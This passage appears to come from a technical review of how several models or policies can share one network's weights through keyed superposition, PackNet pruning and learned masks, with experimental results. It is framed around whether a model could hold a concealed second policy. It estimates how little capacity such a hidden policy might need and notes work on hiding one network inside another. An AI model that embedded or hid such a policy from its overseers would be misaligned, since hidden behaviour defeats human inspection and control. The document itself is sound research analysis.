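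A model whose memory is full can still learn something new, but only by losing some of what it has stored. When Morris and colleagues gave a full model more random data, it stored less about each sequence. Similarly, the saturated language model could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. When Thinking Machines trained small sets of added weights on more data than those weights could hold, learning became less efficient, but the loss did not reach a fixed floor. A full model could therefore learn a second policy by losing whatever contributed least to its training performance, such as its most obscure facts.

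Training also does not automatically fill spare capacity. Song and Ye trained models on division modulo a prime number, a task that a model can solve by memorising the examples or by learning the rule. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorise every example but learned the rule straight away. Song and Ye suggest that a model adopts whichever solution it can learn faster, and that memorising slows sharply as the data take up more of the model's capacity. By their formula, memorising takes about 37 passes through the data when the data would fill a tenth of the model's capacity, and about 3,100 when they would fill half.

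## Experiments with keys: adding models together and retrieving one

Parameter superposition, Cheung and colleagues' method of adding scrambled models together, lets every model use every weight. When a key retrieves one model from the sum, the others stay scrambled and act as noise, and the amount of noise determines how many models fit.

### Storing and retrieving

Consider one layer with N inputs. Let W₁ to W_K be the weight matrices that K tasks need in that layer, and let each task i have a key Cᵢ, an N-by-N matrix with an inverse. The network stores

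W = W₁C₁⁻¹ + W₂C₂⁻¹ + … + W_K C_K⁻¹.

To retrieve model k, multiply the sum by its key:

WCₖ = Wₖ + (the sum of WᵢCᵢ⁻¹Cₖ over all other models i).

The key cancels its own inverse, so Wₖ is recovered intact, while every other model is left multiplied by a mismatched pair of keys. Cheung and colleagues use random keys that preserve the length of any vector, as a rotation does. These keys turn the other models in random directions without making them larger, and in a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

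The simplest key is a list of plus and minus signs, one per input. Suppose a neuron has four inputs, with weights (1, 2, −1, 3) in model A and (2, 1, −1, 2) in model B. A's key is (+, −, +, −) and B's is (+, +, −, −). Multiplying each model's weights by its key gives (1, −2, −1, −3) and (2, 1, 1, −2), and the network stores their sum, (3, −1, 0, −5). Applying A's key again gives (3, 1, 0, 5). For the input (1, 1, −1, 1), model A alone would output 7, and the retrieved version outputs 9. Adding A and B without keys would have given 13. An error of 2 is still large, but the random signs cancel more completely when a neuron has hundreds of inputs.

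Because (WCₖ)x equals W(Cₖx), the network can apply the key to each layer's input instead of unscrambling the weights. For a sign key, this means flipping the signs of some of the inputs. Each layer has its own key.

The engineer also doesn't have to train the models separately and add them afterwards. Cheung and colleagues show that if the network trains with key k in place, gradient descent changes model k almost exactly as it would if that model were trained alone. The same changes act like random noise on a model with a different key, so the method reduces catastrophic forgetting. Training on the second task still alters every weight that the first task uses, but mostly in directions that don't affect the first task's outputs.

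### What the keys cost

Cheung and colleagues compared four kinds of key. The table shows what each kind adds to a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs.

| Key | What it does to the inputs | Extra numbers per added model |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Rotates the whole list of inputs at random | 1,000,000 |
| Complex | Turns each input by its own random angle in the complex plane | 1,000 angles |
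| Single-power | Turns each input by k times a fixed angle, for model k | 1 |
| Binary | Flips the signs of about half the inputs | 1,000 signs |

Rotation keys save no space, since each takes a million numbers, as many as a new layer. The complex and single-power keys are small, but they need a network with complex weights. Each complex weight consists of two numbers, so the host network doubles in size before it stores a second model. Binary keys work with ordinary weights and take one bit per input, or 1,000 bits here, compared with 32 million bits for a new layer.

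In networks with 256 units per hidden layer, rotation keys preserved the first task best, followed by complex keys and then binary ones. With 2,000 units, the difference between complex and binary keys was negligible. Cheung and colleagues therefore used binary keys for most of their experiments.

### How much noise is left

The noise from binary keys is easy to estimate for a single neuron. Let w be its weights for the current task, x its input, and a the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when w and x point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The correct output is a|w||x|, where |w| and |x| are the lengths of w and x.

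Each of the other K − 1 models adds a sum of N products with random signs. These sums average zero. If no few inputs dominate, each has a mean square of about |w|²|x|²/N, assuming that all the models have weights of similar size. The models' contributions are independent, so their mean squares add up. Relative to the correct output, the typical noise is

(1/a) × √((K − 1)/N).

When weights and input are well aligned, a is close to 1 and the noise is about √((K − 1)/N) times the signal, where K is the number of models and N is the width. Cheung and colleagues derive the same scaling by assuming that every input contributes a similar small share of the output. For 50 models, the noise is about 0.62 times the signal at a width of 128 and 0.15 times at 2,048.

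That difference in noise has a large effect on the error rate. In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) analysed the related problem of retrieving one symbol from a sum of random vectors. By their formula for a choice between two symbols, noise of 0.62 gives the wrong answer 13% of the time, while noise of 0.15 gives it about twice in a million. A network that stores models is more complicated, because the noise passes through several layers, but it too can tolerate noise too small to change which answer scores highest.

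The estimate depends heavily on how closely w and x align. As an illustration that goes beyond Cheung and colleagues' own results, suppose that w and x point in unrelated random directions. Their cosine is then typically about 1/√N, and the relative noise becomes √(K − 1), which doesn't depend on the layer's width. With 50 models the noise is seven times the signal, and with just two it is already as large as the signal.

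Real data avoid this problem because they vary in far fewer ways than they have inputs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, for example, so most combinations of pixel values never occur. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights by multiples of the inputs it receives. If those inputs occupy only d of the N dimensions, the learned part of the weights lies in the same d dimensions, and the typical cosine is about 1/√d. The relative noise is then

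√((K − 1)d/N).

With d = 10, 50 models produce noise of 0.49 at a width of 2,048 and about 2 at a width of 128. In this picture, each model takes up d of the N available dimensions, and K models can be packed together as long as K × d is well below N. A model whose inputs used all N dimensions would leave no room for another, which is consistent with the theoretical limits on packing large networks. Cheung and colleagues assume that natural inputs such as images and speech have few dimensions.

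### Fifty shuffled versions of one dataset

The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each task applied its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image, and the network had to identify the digit. The network had two hidden layers, whose width Cheung and colleagues varied from 128 to 2,048 units. It trained on 50 such tasks in turn, with 1,000 batches of images and a new binary key for each task.

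Wider networks stayed much more accurate on the first task after training on the other 49. Cheung and colleagues describe accuracy at a width of 2,048 as virtually unchanged. *Beneficial Perturbation Network for designing general adaptive artificial intelligence systems* (2020) gives a less favourable reading of the same graph, with accuracy falling from 96% to about 90% at a width of 2,048 and from 95% to 50% at a width of 128. Both accounts are consistent with the noise formula, in which noise falls as width grows, although the formula applies less directly to the first layer. That layer reads the image's 784 pixels, so its estimated noise is 0.25 at every width.

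The paper's main comparison uses average accuracy on the last ten tasks after training on all 50. Binary keys reached 97.6%, complex keys 97.4% and single-power keys 97.2%, while an ordinary network reached 61.8%. But this average leaves out the first 40 tasks, which had the most interference, and even the oldest task it includes had only nine tasks trained after it. The method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, which uses no keys and only slows learning on important weights, scored 97.0% on the same measure. The comparison therefore shows that superposition keeps a network from forgetting recent tasks, but it provides little evidence about how many models a network can hold.

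Wortsman and colleagues later tested binary keys on up to 250 shuffled tasks, as a comparison for their own method.

| Tasks learned | Accuracy with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units | Accuracy with two hidden layers of 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| 50 | 83.6% | 94.7% |
| 100 | 64.6% | 87.8% |
| 150 | 51.2% | 78.4% |
| 200 | 42.7% | 69.1% |
| 250 | 36.7% | 61.1% |

The upper bounds for these networks were about 95% and 97% throughout. The larger network lost two percentage points with 50 tasks but more than 35 with 250. It had no sharp capacity limit, so the number of models that fit depends on how much accuracy an engineer will give up. Cheung and colleagues did not determine the maximum, but expected it to depend on the network's design and the tasks.

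Shuffled digits are also an easy test. A network with 128 units per layer can classify the digits with about 95% accuracy, so one task needs only a small part of a network with 2,048 units per layer. The tasks are also less independent than they look, because shuffling the pixels changes what the first layer has to learn, but the later layers could in principle be the same for all 50 tasks.

### Rotating images and harder tasks

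Real conditions often change gradually, as when day turns into night. To imitate this, Cheung and colleagues slowly rotated images of digits and of clothing during training, completing a full turn every 1,000 steps. They changed the key every 100 steps and reused the same ten keys on each turn. An ordinary network's accuracy on upright images fell as the training images turned away from upright and recovered as they returned. The accuracy of the networks with keys varied much less.

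They then used a different key at every step, which made the network store 1,000 models instead of ten. Accuracy fell because each model received a hundredth as much training data as before and there was more interference between models, but it stayed above that of the ordinary network. Blending the keys of neighbouring steps recovered some of the loss by making the models less independent, so that those for nearly identical angles could share part of what they learned.

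The largest network in the study was ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers. It learned ten kinds of object from the CIFAR-10 dataset, then four sets of ten from CIFAR-100, with 20,000 training steps on each set. With binary keys, its accuracy on the first ten kinds hardly changed, even though all five tasks shared one output layer. An ordinary network lost most of its accuracy on the first task, and giving each task its own output layer only partly solved the problem. The result extends the method to a more realistic network, but that network stored just five models, and the reported accuracy covers only the first.

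*Beneficial Perturbation Network* tested binary keys on more varied tasks, using a network already trained on a large collection of photographs and eight image datasets in sequence, including flowers, birds, aircraft and house numbers. Adding a small set of task-specific numbers to the layers raised average accuracy by 7.5% over binary keys alone. The paper attributes the original method's weakness to its random keys, which overlap more as tasks accumulate. Binary keys alone still did considerably better than Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method on these datasets, a larger advantage than on the shuffled digits.

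*SuperFormer* (Zeman, Pucer and colleagues, 2023) extended superposition to transformers that classify text documents. Its method slightly outperformed the others tested, including the original form of parameter superposition, and used little extra memory.

### Models that share a base

Engineers now usually start from a large pretrained model, called the base, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a particular task. A company may have dozens of fine-tuned models that differ only slightly from one another. In *RanDeS*, Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied superposition to the differences.

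Zhou and colleagues subtract the base model's weights from each fine-tuned model's weights. They scramble each difference with its own key, add the results together, and store the sum next to an unmodified copy of the base model. To run model i, the system unscrambles the sum with key i, multiplies the result by a scaling factor, and adds it to the base model's weights.

Zhou and colleagues' keys combine two operations. One flips the signs of random columns in each weight matrix, as in Cheung and colleagues' binary method. The other shuffles whole layers, so that the difference for layer 3 of one model may be added to the difference for layer 9 of another. A computer can regenerate both from a short random seed, so each extra model needs almost no memory. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the signs with random numbers of varying size, accuracy dropped sharply. They suggest that keys that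 change a vector's length disturb the cancellation of noise.

The most direct alternative is to add the differences to the base without keys and use the single model for every task. The table compares both approaches against separate fine-tuned models. CLIP is a family of models that match images to text, and Flan-T5 is a language model trained to follow instructions.

| Base model | Fine-tuned models | Accuracy of separate models | Accuracy with keys | Accuracy without keys | Storage for separate models | Storage with keys |
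|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller version | 8 | 90.3% | 89.9% | 69.8% | 2.84 GB | 0.89 GB |
| CLIP, larger version | 20 | 94.2% | 93.5% | 73.8% | 25.84 GB | 2.87 GB |
| Flan-T5 | 8 | 86.4% | 86.4% | 79.6% | 9.52 GB | 2.38 GB |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 82.0% | 76.6% | 70.0% | 3.49 GB | 1.00 GB |

For the smaller CLIP model, keys cut storage by a factor of 3.2 and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from the sign flips, which reached 89.6% on their own, compared with 81.3% for layer shuffling. For Flan-T5, keys cut storage by a factor of four with no average loss of accuracy. But the unmodified Flan-T5 already scored 75.7%, so the eight differences had to add only about 11 points. For the larger CLIP model, the accuracy gap from separate models was 0.1 points with eight tasks and 0.7 with 20, while storage stayed the same.

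GPT-2 did much worse on average, but the drop in accuracy varied widely between tasks. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 61.0%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it fell only from 82.1% to 81.0%. Layer shuffling worked better than sign flips for GPT-2, the reverse of the result for CLIP. Zhou and colleagues say that the method relies on still-unidentified properties that weights acquire during fine-tuning.

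A shared base makes packing easier because the system retrieves the base exactly, and only each model's differences from it are noisy. Suppose each model's difference vector is 1% as long as the base's weight vector. With eight models, the seven unwanted difference vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so their sum is √7, or about 2.6, times as long as one of them, which adds noise equal to 2.6% of the base. Seven unrelated models of full size would instead add noise 2.6 times as large as the model being retrieved. The wanted difference is still smaller than the noise, but it can take effect because fine-tuning has aligned it with the task's inputs.

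The weight changes from fine-tuning also contain little information. Engineers have rounded them to one bit per weight without harming performance, and Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Compression Ceiling*, developed a way to compress them heavily without using any data. Other methods save similar amounts of space without random keys. *Model Merging* (2026) describes one that keeps only the strongest directions of change for each task. With T tasks, each keeps 1/T of its directions, so the total stays about twice the size of the original model. *Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights* (2025) reports a method that rebuilds seven compressed image models with an average accuracy less than 3% below the originals, using 59% of the storage.

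The fine-tuning results are more relevant to the safety question than the shuffled digits, because a concealed second policy would probably share most of its host's knowledge. They suggest that many variants of one model can coexist with little loss of accuracy. But Zhou and colleagues had two advantages that a concealed policy would lack. They store a second set of numbers about as large as the part of the model they fine-tuned, and they rebuild each model outside the network, which took 0.3 seconds for the smaller CLIP model and 0.7 for the larger. Later work has used keys to hide one network inside another, and an uncertain key causes separate accuracy problems.

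### Adding updates without a key

In one recent experiment, the base model itself served as the key. Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, took seven CLIP models with the same layout but different pretraining data. For each of eight image tasks, they trained a separate adapter for every model. An adapter is a small update added to frozen weights, here the product of two narrow matrices. They then summed the seven adapters for each task and gave all seven models the same sum, without a key or any unscrambling.

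The models averaged 59.85% accuracy without adapters, 90.34% with their own adapters and 90.06% with the sum of all seven. When Watanabe and colleagues left a model's own adapter out of the sum, the other six improved its accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points on average, so each model's gain came mostly from its own adapter. The absolute cosine similarity between adapters for different models averaged about 0.001, compared with 0.42 for two adapters trained on the same model and task from different random starting points.

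Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, explain these nearly perpendicular directions by the arbitrary order in which a model arranges its internal numbers. Part of a transformer multiplies matching entries in two lists of numbers and adds up the products. Reordering both lists in the same way, or flipping the same signs in both, doesn't change the result. If separate pretraining runs produce these arrangements independently and at random, each model in effect has its own random key. Under that assumption and some conditions on training, the cosine between adapters should typically be below about 0.007 for models of this size, which fits the measurements.

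Perpendicular adapters can also still be identified after they are added together. Kawamoto and colleagues could detect a known adapter in a sum by measuring how far the sum points in that adapter's direction. The method requires a copy of the adapter, so it would not reveal an update nobody has seen before.

The experiment is weaker evidence about storage than its accuracy suggests. The seven base models remain separate, and only their adapters share weights. Kawamoto and colleagues point out that an exact sum of seven adapters takes as much space as the seven adapters, unless it is compressed further. Watanabe and colleagues also trained one ordinary adapter for all seven models. It used a seventh of the space and reached 89.34% accuracy, less than a percentage point below the sum, which means much of what the seven separate adapters stored was unnecessary.

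## Experiments with pruning: giving each task its own share of the weights

With keys, every model uses every weight, and the noise grows with each model added. Pruning avoids that noise by reserving some weights for each task and never changing them again, so training on a later task can't worsen performance on an earlier one.

### How PackNet divides a network

PackNet, the method of Mallya and Lazebnik, relies on the fact that a trained network usually contains many weights that barely affect its output. It works as follows:

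1. Train the network on the first task.
2. In each layer, rank the weights by size, ignoring their signs, and set the smallest 50% or 75% to zero.
3. Retrain the remaining weights briefly to recover the lost accuracy, then freeze them.
4. Train the zeroed weights on the next task. The frozen weights still take part in the calculation but do not change.
5. Prune the new task's weights in the same way, retrain the survivors and freeze them. Return to step 4 for each further task.

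Suppose a small block of the network has 25 weights. Pruning removes 15 and leaves 10 for the first task. Training on the second task updates those 15, and another round of pruning frees five of them for a third task. To run the second task, the network uses the 20 weights kept for the first two tasks and sets the other five to zero.

Each task uses its own weights and those of all earlier tasks, so the only extra information to store is which task each weight belongs to. With four tasks, this takes two bits per 32-bit weight, or 1/16 of the network's size.

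If every round removes 75% of the current task's weights, the shares shrink by a quarter from one task to the next:

| Task | Weights it can train | Weights it keeps | Weights it runs on | Weights still free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Second | 75% | 18.75% | 43.75% | 56.25% |
| Third | 56.25% | 14.1% | 57.8% | 42.2% |
| Fourth | 42.2% | 10.5% | 68.4% | 31.6% |

After four tasks, about 32% of the weights are still free. But at this rate a tenth task would keep only 1.9% of the weights and a twentieth about 0.1%.

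### Four image tasks in one network

Mallya and Lazebnik tested the method mainly on VGG-16, an image-recognition network with about 134 million weights in the layers that the tasks share. The first task was ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They then added three smaller datasets, one each of birds, cars and flowers, in all six possible orders, and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of images that each version misclassified.

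| Task | Separate networks | Packed, 75% pruned after ImageNet | Packed, 50% pruned after ImageNet | ImageNet network with new output layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42% | 30.87% | 29.33% | 28.42% |
| Birds | 22.57% | 24.95% | 25.72% | 36.76% |
| Cars | 13.97% | 15.75% | 18.08% | 56.42% |
| Flowers | 8.65% | 9.75% | 10.09% | 20.50% |
| Total size | 2,173 MB | 595 MB | 595 MB | 562 MB |

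With 75% pruning, the packed network took up 27% of the space of four separate networks and made 9% to 13% more mistakes on each task.

The three added datasets are small, with at most 8,144 training images each, so they provide little evidence about adding a second task as demanding as the first. Mallya and Lazebnik therefore added Places365, which has 1.8 million photographs of scenes, to a network that they had pruned by 75% after training it on ImageNet. The error on Places365 was 46.99%, compared with 46.35% for a separate network. The two tasks together took 576 megabytes instead of 1,096. Most of the loss of accuracy was again on ImageNet, where the error was 30.87%, as before.

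A network trained on both datasets at once did slightly better on Places365, at 45.98%, but much worse on ImageNet, at 33.49%. So dividing the weights can work better than sharing them all, perhaps because joint training has to balance datasets that may need different settings.

VGG-16 is large and highly redundant, so Mallya and Lazebnik repeated the four-task experiment on two more compact networks, pruning each by 50% after training on ImageNet. ImageNet error rose by 0.45 percentage points for ResNet-50 (27 million parameters) and 0.04 points for DenseNet-121 (8.6 million), compared with 0.91 points for VGG-16 (140 million). Parameter count alone does not predict how much accuracy packing loses, because DenseNet-121, the smallest network, lost the least on its first task but did worse than ResNet-50 on the added ones. On cars, its error was 2.4 points higher than a separate network's,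 while the gap for ResNet-50 was 0.8 points.

On the flower dataset, both compact networks made fewer mistakes when packed than when trained separately. The dataset has only 2,040 training images, and Mallya and Lazebnik suggest that a full-sized network overfits them, learning their accidental details. The packed network had fewer weights to train, so it was probably less able to overfit.

### Which tasks bear the cost

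Pruning reduces accuracy on the first task even before a second task is added. For VGG-16, freeing half the weights raised the ImageNet error by 0.91 points, and freeing three-quarters raised it by 2.45. Some of this loss may come from the pruning technique. Mallya and Lazebnik removed the weights all at once for simplicity, although earlier work got better results by removing them gradually.

Pruning the first task more heavily helps the later ones. When the first round freed 75% of the weights instead of 50%, the error on cars fell from 18.08% to 15.75%. An engineer can therefore choose how to divide the loss of accuracy between tasks.

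Tasks added later also have higher error because they have fewer weights to train. With 50% pruning after ImageNet, the error on cars was 16.00% when that task was the first of three added, 18.34% when it was second and 19.91% when it was third. Across the three datasets, moving a task from first to third raised its error by about three percentage points. Mallya and Lazebnik recommend adding the hardest or least related task first.

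The packed models are not independent, because each later task reuses the features of earlier ones. In one test, a new task trained the free half of VGG-16 and then gave up 90% of those weights, leaving it with 5% of the network. After retraining, its error was only slightly higher than before pruning:

| Task | Before pruning | With 5% of the network's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 15.75% | 17.84% |
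| Birds | 24.13% | 24.72% |
| Flowers | 8.96% | 9.48% |

The bird classifier needs more of VGG-16 than its own 5% of the weights, because it also runs on the frozen half, which already detects fur, feathers, edges and much else from ImageNet. Deleting the ImageNet weights would therefore ruin the bird classifier, but ImageNet classification doesn't depend on the bird weights.

If a concealed second policy used its host's features in the same way, 5% might be a better guide to the capacity it needs than the size of an independent model. However, the policy would lack the protection that PackNet provides by freezing weights.

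Pruning whole filters, the groups of weights that each detect one pattern, would let PackNet run several tasks in a single pass, since the network could keep the new filters' outputs away from the older tasks. But whole filters were much harder to remove than individual weights. Mallya and Lazebnik could remove only about 30% of the filters without badly damaging accuracy on ImageNet, and most of those were in the last few layers. That left room for one added task, on which the network performed poorly, with errors of 34.78% on cars and 35.73% on birds.

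### When the free weights run short

After four tasks, nearly a third of the network was still free. In *Compacting, Picking and Growing for Unforgetting Continual Learning*, Hung, Tu and colleagues (2019) tested PackNet on a longer sequence of 20 tasks. Each task covered five of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. PackNet's average accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 78.8% for 20 separate networks.

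The gap between PackNet and the separate networks widened sharply after the sixth task. On the first six tasks, PackNet was only 1.5 points behind on average, and it was more accurate on the first two. On the remaining 14, it was 15.4 points behind on average, with the largest gap, 23.4 points, on the eighth task. Accuracy on earlier tasks never fell, so the shortage of free weights reduced accuracy only on the later ones.

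A version of PackNet that could expand to twice the original number of weights recovered most of the loss, reaching 77.1%. Hung and colleagues then improved on it by changing which old weights a new task uses. PackNet makes each new task use all the old weights. As these accumulate, they increasingly dominate the calculation, and the few trainable weights have trouble changing its result. The new method instead learns a mask that selects the useful old weights, a technique taken from Mallya and colleagues' work on masks over fixed weights. It adds new weights only if a task misses its accuracy target.

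This method reached 80.9% accuracy, slightly better than separate networks, with 1.5 times the original number of weights. It still had spare weights equal to 41% of the original network. Masks and output layers also take up space, so the saving in storage was smaller than the saving in weights. The total was 278 megabytes, compared with 128 for one network and 2,565 for twenty.

The packed network could beat separate ones because these tasks had much in common. Each had only 2,500 training images, so features learned on earlier tasks were valuable. The same method also fit four face tasks into an ordinary network without expanding it, leaving 0.3% of the weights unused. It lost about one point on gender, gained about one on facial expression, and hardly changed the results for identity and age.

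Other methods also select which old weights each task reuses. *Winning SubNetworks*, described in *Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks* (2023), learns the weights and masks together instead of pruning after training. It compresses the masks, so storage grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

### Packing policies for a robot arm

A robot's network stores policies, which choose actions, whereas image classifiers only label their inputs. In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) tested seven methods on a simulated robot arm that learned tasks such as hammering, closing a tap and unplugging a peg. The arm learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards for good results. The main test had ten tasks, repeated once to make a sequence of 20.

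The policy network was small, with four layers of 256 neurons and about 200,000 weights before the output layers. For the 20-task sequence, PackNet reserved 5% of the weights for each task, or about 10,000. This equal division prevents later tasks from getting ever smaller shares, but the engineer must know the number of tasks in advance.

PackNet succeeded in 80% of attempts across the 20 tasks, the best result of any method tested. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method of slowing learning on important weights reached 60%, and ordinary sequential training reached 5%. A network trained on all ten different tasks at once reached at most 65%.

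Wołczyk and colleagues compared PackNet's learning curves, but not these success rates, with those of separate networks. Their score is zero if a task's success rate, averaged over training, is the same as in a separate network, and positive if it is higher. PackNet scored 0.19, so packing did not slow learning overall, because the benefit of old features outweighed the shortage of trainable weights.

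PackNet handled repeated tasks poorly. By the second half of the sequence, the network already contained a working policy for every task, but PackNet still set aside another 5% of the weights for each and trained them anew. The learning score fell from 0.21 in the first half to 0.17 in the second. The experimenters also told the network which task it was doing, which it could not have worked out from the observations alone.

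PackNet's performance depended on the order of the tasks as well as their number. It reached 83% on the ten tasks in their standard order and 72% averaged over 20 random orders. On a different set of 30 tasks, also in random orders, it reached 70%. Although the two sets differ, tripling the number of tasks evidently did not cause a collapse like the one on CIFAR-100.

Later experiments suggest that a shortage of weights was not the main problem here. In *Continual Task Allocation in Meta-Policy Network via Sparse Prompting*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave PackNet layers of 1,024 neurons, which increased the number of weights about 16-fold. Its success rate was 80% on ten tasks and 78% on 20, no better than in the small network.

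Interference from frozen weights is a more likely explanation. Wołczyk and colleagues trained networks on sequences of three tasks in which the first was helpful for the third and the second was much less helpful. Networks that went straight from the first task to the third had an average learning score of 0.57. With the second task in between, PackNet scored 0.19, even though it had preserved everything from the first. PackNet had to use the second task's weights too when learning the third, and they seem to have interfered.

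*Mastering Continual Reinforcement Learning through Fine-Grained Sparse Network Allocation* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. Its method compares written descriptions of the tasks and lets similar tasks share neurons, while giving each task some neurons of its own. It also adjusts how strongly the frozen weights affect the output and resets trainable weights attached to neurons that have stopped responding to the input. The method succeeded in 95% of attempts on the ten tasks and 87% on the 20. Without the adjustment for frozen weights, success on the ten tasks fell to 83%, the same as PackNet's.

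Small differences between these methods may not mean much. Yang and colleagues reported 92% for their own method on the ten tasks, but Zheng and colleagues got 73% when they reran it. PackNet's results vary even more. It succeeded in 29% of attempts on the ten tasks in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and scored 0.24 on 20 robot tasks in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In the 2026 experiment, a method that adds a new network for each task reached only 33%, so a lack of space can't explain the low scores. The training set-up probably made the tasks hard to learn.

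### Small sets of weights in language models

Recent work on language models has borrowed the idea of confining each kind of training to its own weights. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, sorted instructions into six categories, such as remembering, analysing and creating. For each category they selected the weights with the largest gradients, where a small change would most affect the loss. The six sets overlapped by less than 0.002% on average. During further training on 1.4 million instructions, a classifier assigned each example to a category, and the example could change only that category's weights. On five tests of programming, exam questions and mathematics, this method had the highest average score of those compared.

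This arrangement is looser than PackNet. The whole model still runs on every input, so the six sets are not separate models that an engineer can switch on and off. The low overlap is also weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues measured the gradients while the model named an instruction's category, not while it carried out the instruction. Small, randomly chosen sets of weights also tend to overlap little. Jiang and colleagues caution that the separation does not prove that the sets work independently.

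Reinforcement learning can change only a minority of a model's weights even when nothing restricts which weights it can change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that it changed only 5% to 30% of the weights in ten language models. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changes far more. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning changed about 85% to 95% of the weights in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

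A new behaviour can therefore require changes to relatively few weights, much as learning to classify birds and flowers did in VGG-16. But the model still uses the unchanged weights, so they are not spare. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that training runs with different data, or even different algorithms, changed many of the same weights, far more than chance would predict. Two behaviours trained this way might therefore need conflicting changes to the same weights, whereas PackNet would have trained each on separate weights.

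## Experiments with learned masks: one fixed network, many on/off patterns

PackNet runs out of free weights because it reserves some for each task. With learned masks, the weights stay fixed and training only selects which ones to switch on for each task, so two tasks can use the same weight without either damaging the other.

### Learning a mask by gradient descent

Gradient descent works by small adjustments, but a mask contains only 0s and 1s. The usual solution is to train a score for each weight, which can take any value, and derive the mask from the scores. *Piggyback* switches on the weights whose scores exceed a fixed threshold. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) introduced the edge-popup method, which switches on a fixed percentage of the weights in each layer, those with the highest scores.

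Scores alone don't solve the problem. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask as it was, so the true gradient is zero. Both methods therefore use a deliberate approximation called a straight-through estimate. The network applies the on/off mask when it computes its output, but the training procedure calculates gradients as if the mask were equal to the scores. Each score s then changes by the rule

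new s = s − α × g × z × w,

where w is the fixed weight, z is the input that the weight multiplies, g is the rate at which the loss rises as the neuron's total input rises, and α sets the size of the step.

Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3, with scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and every input is 1. If the mask keeps the two weights with the highest scores, the total is −0.3. Now let g be −1, so that a larger total would lower the loss, and let α be 0.5. The new scores are 0.85, 0 and 0.35. The mask now keeps the third weight instead of the second, and the total rises to 0.8.

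The third weight's score rose even while the weight was switched off, which is how switched-off weights can return. Ramanujan and colleagues proved that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch of examples if the loss is smooth enough and the rest of the mask stays the same. Learning the scores takes about as much computation as ordinary training. After training, the engineer discards the scores and keeps only the mask.

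### Masks over a trained network

Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik tested *Piggyback* on a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. They learned one mask and one output layer for each of five other datasets: birds, cars, flowers, paintings and sketches. On every dataset, the masked network's error was within one percentage point of a separately fine-tuned network's. On cars it was slightly lower, at 11.9% compared with 12.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet did not change, unlike with PackNet. The order of the tasks didn't matter either, because each mask depends only on the original network.

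The masks did less well on the more compact ResNet-50, where their error was higher than a separate network's on all five datasets, by 0.9 points on sketches and 4.3 points on paintings.

A mask can only remove connections, not strengthen a weight or reverse its sign, so *Piggyback* relies on the original network already computing features that the new task can use.

### Masks over a random network

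Supermasks in Superposition (SupSup), by Wortsman and colleagues, uses a network whose weights are never trained. All the weights in a layer have the same size, and their signs are random. Ramanujan and colleagues had already shown that masking random weights could work for one large task. They found a subnetwork of a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. The subnetwork was smaller than ResNet-34, but the full random network was much larger.

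Wortsman and colleagues divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 100 tasks of ten categories each to make the SplitImageNet benchmark. They learned a mask for each task over a single ResNet-50 with random weights, and specified which task each image belonged to. The table includes BatchE, a method that trains the weights on the first task and learns a small set of scaling factors for each later task.

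| Method | Average accuracy | Storage for 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks (upper bound) | 92.55% | 10,223 MB |
| SupSup, largest masks | 89.58% | 195 MB |
| SupSup, medium masks | 88.68% | 101 MB |
| SupSup, smallest masks | 86.37% | 66 MB |
| BatchE | 81.50% | 125 MB |

With its largest masks, SupSup used 2% of the storage that separate networks needed but made about 40% more mistakes. With its smallest masks, it stored 100 tasks in less space than one trained ResNet-50 (102 megabytes).

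Learning a separate mask for each task over fixed weights prevents interference between tasks, but by default it also prevents learning on one task from improving another. *ImpressLearn* (2022) criticises both *Piggyback* and SupSup for this and for the memory that each new task needs, and proposes reusing a fixed set of earlier masks. Wortsman and colleagues' simpler remedy was to start each new mask from the average of the earlier ones. On 20 tasks drawn from CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 89.57% to 91.66%, about the same as the 91.62% achieved by separate networks.

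The longest test used up to 2,500 shuffled versions of MNIST, each as a separate task. A network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units averaged 93.5% accuracy after 2,500 tasks, against an upper bound of 94.7%. It received no task labels and inferred the task from each image. On the same network, parameter superposition had fallen to 36.7% after only 250 tasks.

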